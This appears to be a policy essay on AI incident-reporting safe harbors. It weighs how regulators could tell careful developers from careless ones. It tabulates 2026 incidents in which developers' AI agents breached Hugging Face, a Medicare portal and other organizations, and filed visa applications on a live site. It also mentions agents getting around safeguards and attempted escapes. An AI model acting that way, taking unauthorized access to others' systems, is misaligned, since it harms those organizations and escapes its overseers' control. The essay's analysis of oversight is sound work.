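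A developer that tests more will also look worse, because it will have more failures to report. Suppose a careful developer runs 2,000 tests a year and 1 percent of the results are alarming, while a careless one runs 200 tests and 4 percent are. The careful developer has 20 alarming results and the careless one 8, although the careless one's agents are four times as likely to misbehave. Reporting the number of tests along with the failures would help, but a developer could lower its failure rate by adding thousands of easy tests.

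There are also too few AI developers for regulators to learn how many serious incidents are normal. If a careful developer averages one a year and a careless one averages two, there is a 39 percent chance in any given year that the careful developer has at least as many as the careless one. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about nine years of records, and by then both companies would have replaced their models many times. The FAA has the same difficulty with fatal accidents, but it oversees so many flights that it has plenty of smaller problems to count.

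Legal protection, such as the shield in the 2025 version of SB 813, is worth most to developers with the most to hide. A general limit on liability, such as the one the White House task force has reportedly recommended, does not offset this, because it requires nothing that careless developers would find harder to provide.

For now, though, a safe harbor may offer developers little protection because they face little liability. Fischer and Presta note that the main US anti-hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acted by itself, and that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such attacks. If courts and legislators make developers liable for their agents, a harbor would become more valuable to all developers, especially careless ones.

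### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers had to decide, with no safe harbor, whether to disclose an incident. The dates for the attack on Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), those for Anthropic's break-ins from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the rest from Hoefer and from Fischer and Presta. Where a date is uncertain, the table gives the latest possible date.

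| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who disclosed it first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face, July 16 |
| OpenAI's agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | By late August | A month before it told the Australian government | OpenAI, by email to the government |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations during tests | From April | By July 30 | Anthropic, July 30 |
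| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications on a live government site | May and August | By October | Anthropic, October |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | By early October | Nearly two months before the public did | *The Wall Street Journal*, which asked Google for comment |

A safe harbor can only encourage a developer to disclose hazards it has noticed. When Hugging Face was attacked, it announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so the case is better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than about its honesty.

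In the Medicare case, OpenAI did come forward, but only after a month, and it wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The Frontier Model Forum rightly warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports, but a developer can send a short warning first and the analysis later. SAFE's draft and Moran's bill both allow this.

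Anthropic's disclosures are the best evidence that developers sometimes report what might have stayed hidden. The State Department did not process any of the 20 visa applications, which were incomplete, and might never have traced them. But Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when every developer could expect questions about its own tests. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company reasons to disclose bad news early. Disclosing for either of these reasons would not show that Anthropic was careful.

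Google's case fits the skeptics' argument best, since the company told the public only after a journalist had found out. But an outside lab was running the test, and Google may have thought that the lab should tell the public, or that Google itself had no duty to.

This evidence is too weak to rank the companies. Suppose careful developers disclose 80 percent of such incidents before anyone else does, and careless ones 40 percent. If a developer discloses first in two cases out of two, the chance that it is careful rises from 50 percent to 80. But if public attention after the Hugging Face attack pushed careless developers to disclose 70 percent of their incidents first, the same record raises the chance only to 57 percent. Nobody knows the actual rates, and five cases are too few to estimate them.

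The list also includes only incidents that became public, so a developer with one incident on it may have had many more. Every case involved someone else's computers, and only the visa applications, which did no apparent damage, come close to a near miss. None was a dangerous result that stayed inside a lab, the kind of evidence a safe harbor is supposed to bring out. These cases show that developers already disclose some break-ins without legal protection, so a safe harbor might add little for those.

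### When a harbor would sort developers

A regulator would learn more from the share of a developer's near misses that are reported than from the number reported. To measure this share, someone independent has to find some of the near misses separately and check whether the developer had already reported them.

Suppose a careful developer reports 90 percent of its near misses and a careless one reports 20 percent. An outside evaluator with access to both companies' logs finds five near misses at each. There is a 92 percent chance that the careful developer reported at least four of its five, and less than a 1 percent chance that the careless one did. Five cases from each company could therefore be enough to tell the two apart, which nine years of counting serious incidents could not do. The careful developer's extra testing wouldn't affect the comparison.

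The evaluator has to read a random sample of logs, including those from training runs and unreleased models. If it only follows up cases that journalists or victims have raised, a careless developer can pass by reporting exactly those. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do this, if they have free access to the logs and the companies can't dismiss them for what they find. Developers would also have to keep the logs. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve, and SAFE's draft would have members preserve prompts and records of agents' actions and permissions.

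Developers and evaluators would disagree about what counts as a near miss. An engineer might see an agent's blocked attempt to open a file as a routine error, while the evaluator might see it as an attempted escape. Careful developers would fail the test fairly often unless they and the evaluator had agreed on examples beforehand.

Protection from lawsuits is worth little to careful developers, but a check this accurate would allow the regulator to offer them a reward they want, such as reviewing their new models in 20 days instead of 30. At the earlier figure of $10 million in lost revenue per day, that would save a developer $100 million. A careless developer that kept hiding its near misses would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting the reward, so it would gain less than $1 million on average by applying. If it started reporting honestly to get the reward, the regulator would at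 least receive the evidence.

But a high reporting share shows only that a developer looks for problems and admits to them. The developer may still have far too many near misses, and its models may be unsafe. As with airlines, a better sign of safety is whether a problem comes back after the developer claims to have fixed it. A safe harbor that withdrew protection for repeated failures with the same cause would deter developers that report problems instead of fixing them, provided the regulator could tell whether two failures had the same cause.

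The regulator must also be able to punish developers that fail to report. Under a purely voluntary scheme, a careless developer that fails the check is no worse off than if it had never joined. If developers had to report serious incidents and faced fines like those in Moran's bill, failing the check could also lead to an investigation.

Without independent checks and penalties, a safe harbor would only gather information, but that can still be useful. If one developer reports that its agents found a way around a common safeguard, the others can repair theirs, whether or not the first developer was careful. For this purpose, the harbor should admit everyone, protect reports generously and make them as anonymous as possible, and regulators shouldn't treat a long list of reports as evidence that a developer is careful or careless.

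The two aims conflict, because developers will share less if they know that the regulator is using their reports to judge them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper that compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by agencies without regulatory powers. NASA's role in aviation suggests a way to combine the two aims. An independent body could receive the near misses and pass on the lessons, while the regulator learned only what share of its near misses each developer had reported and whether old problems had returned. Developers would have to trust that body to keep the details from the regulator, and the regulator would have to trust the body's count.
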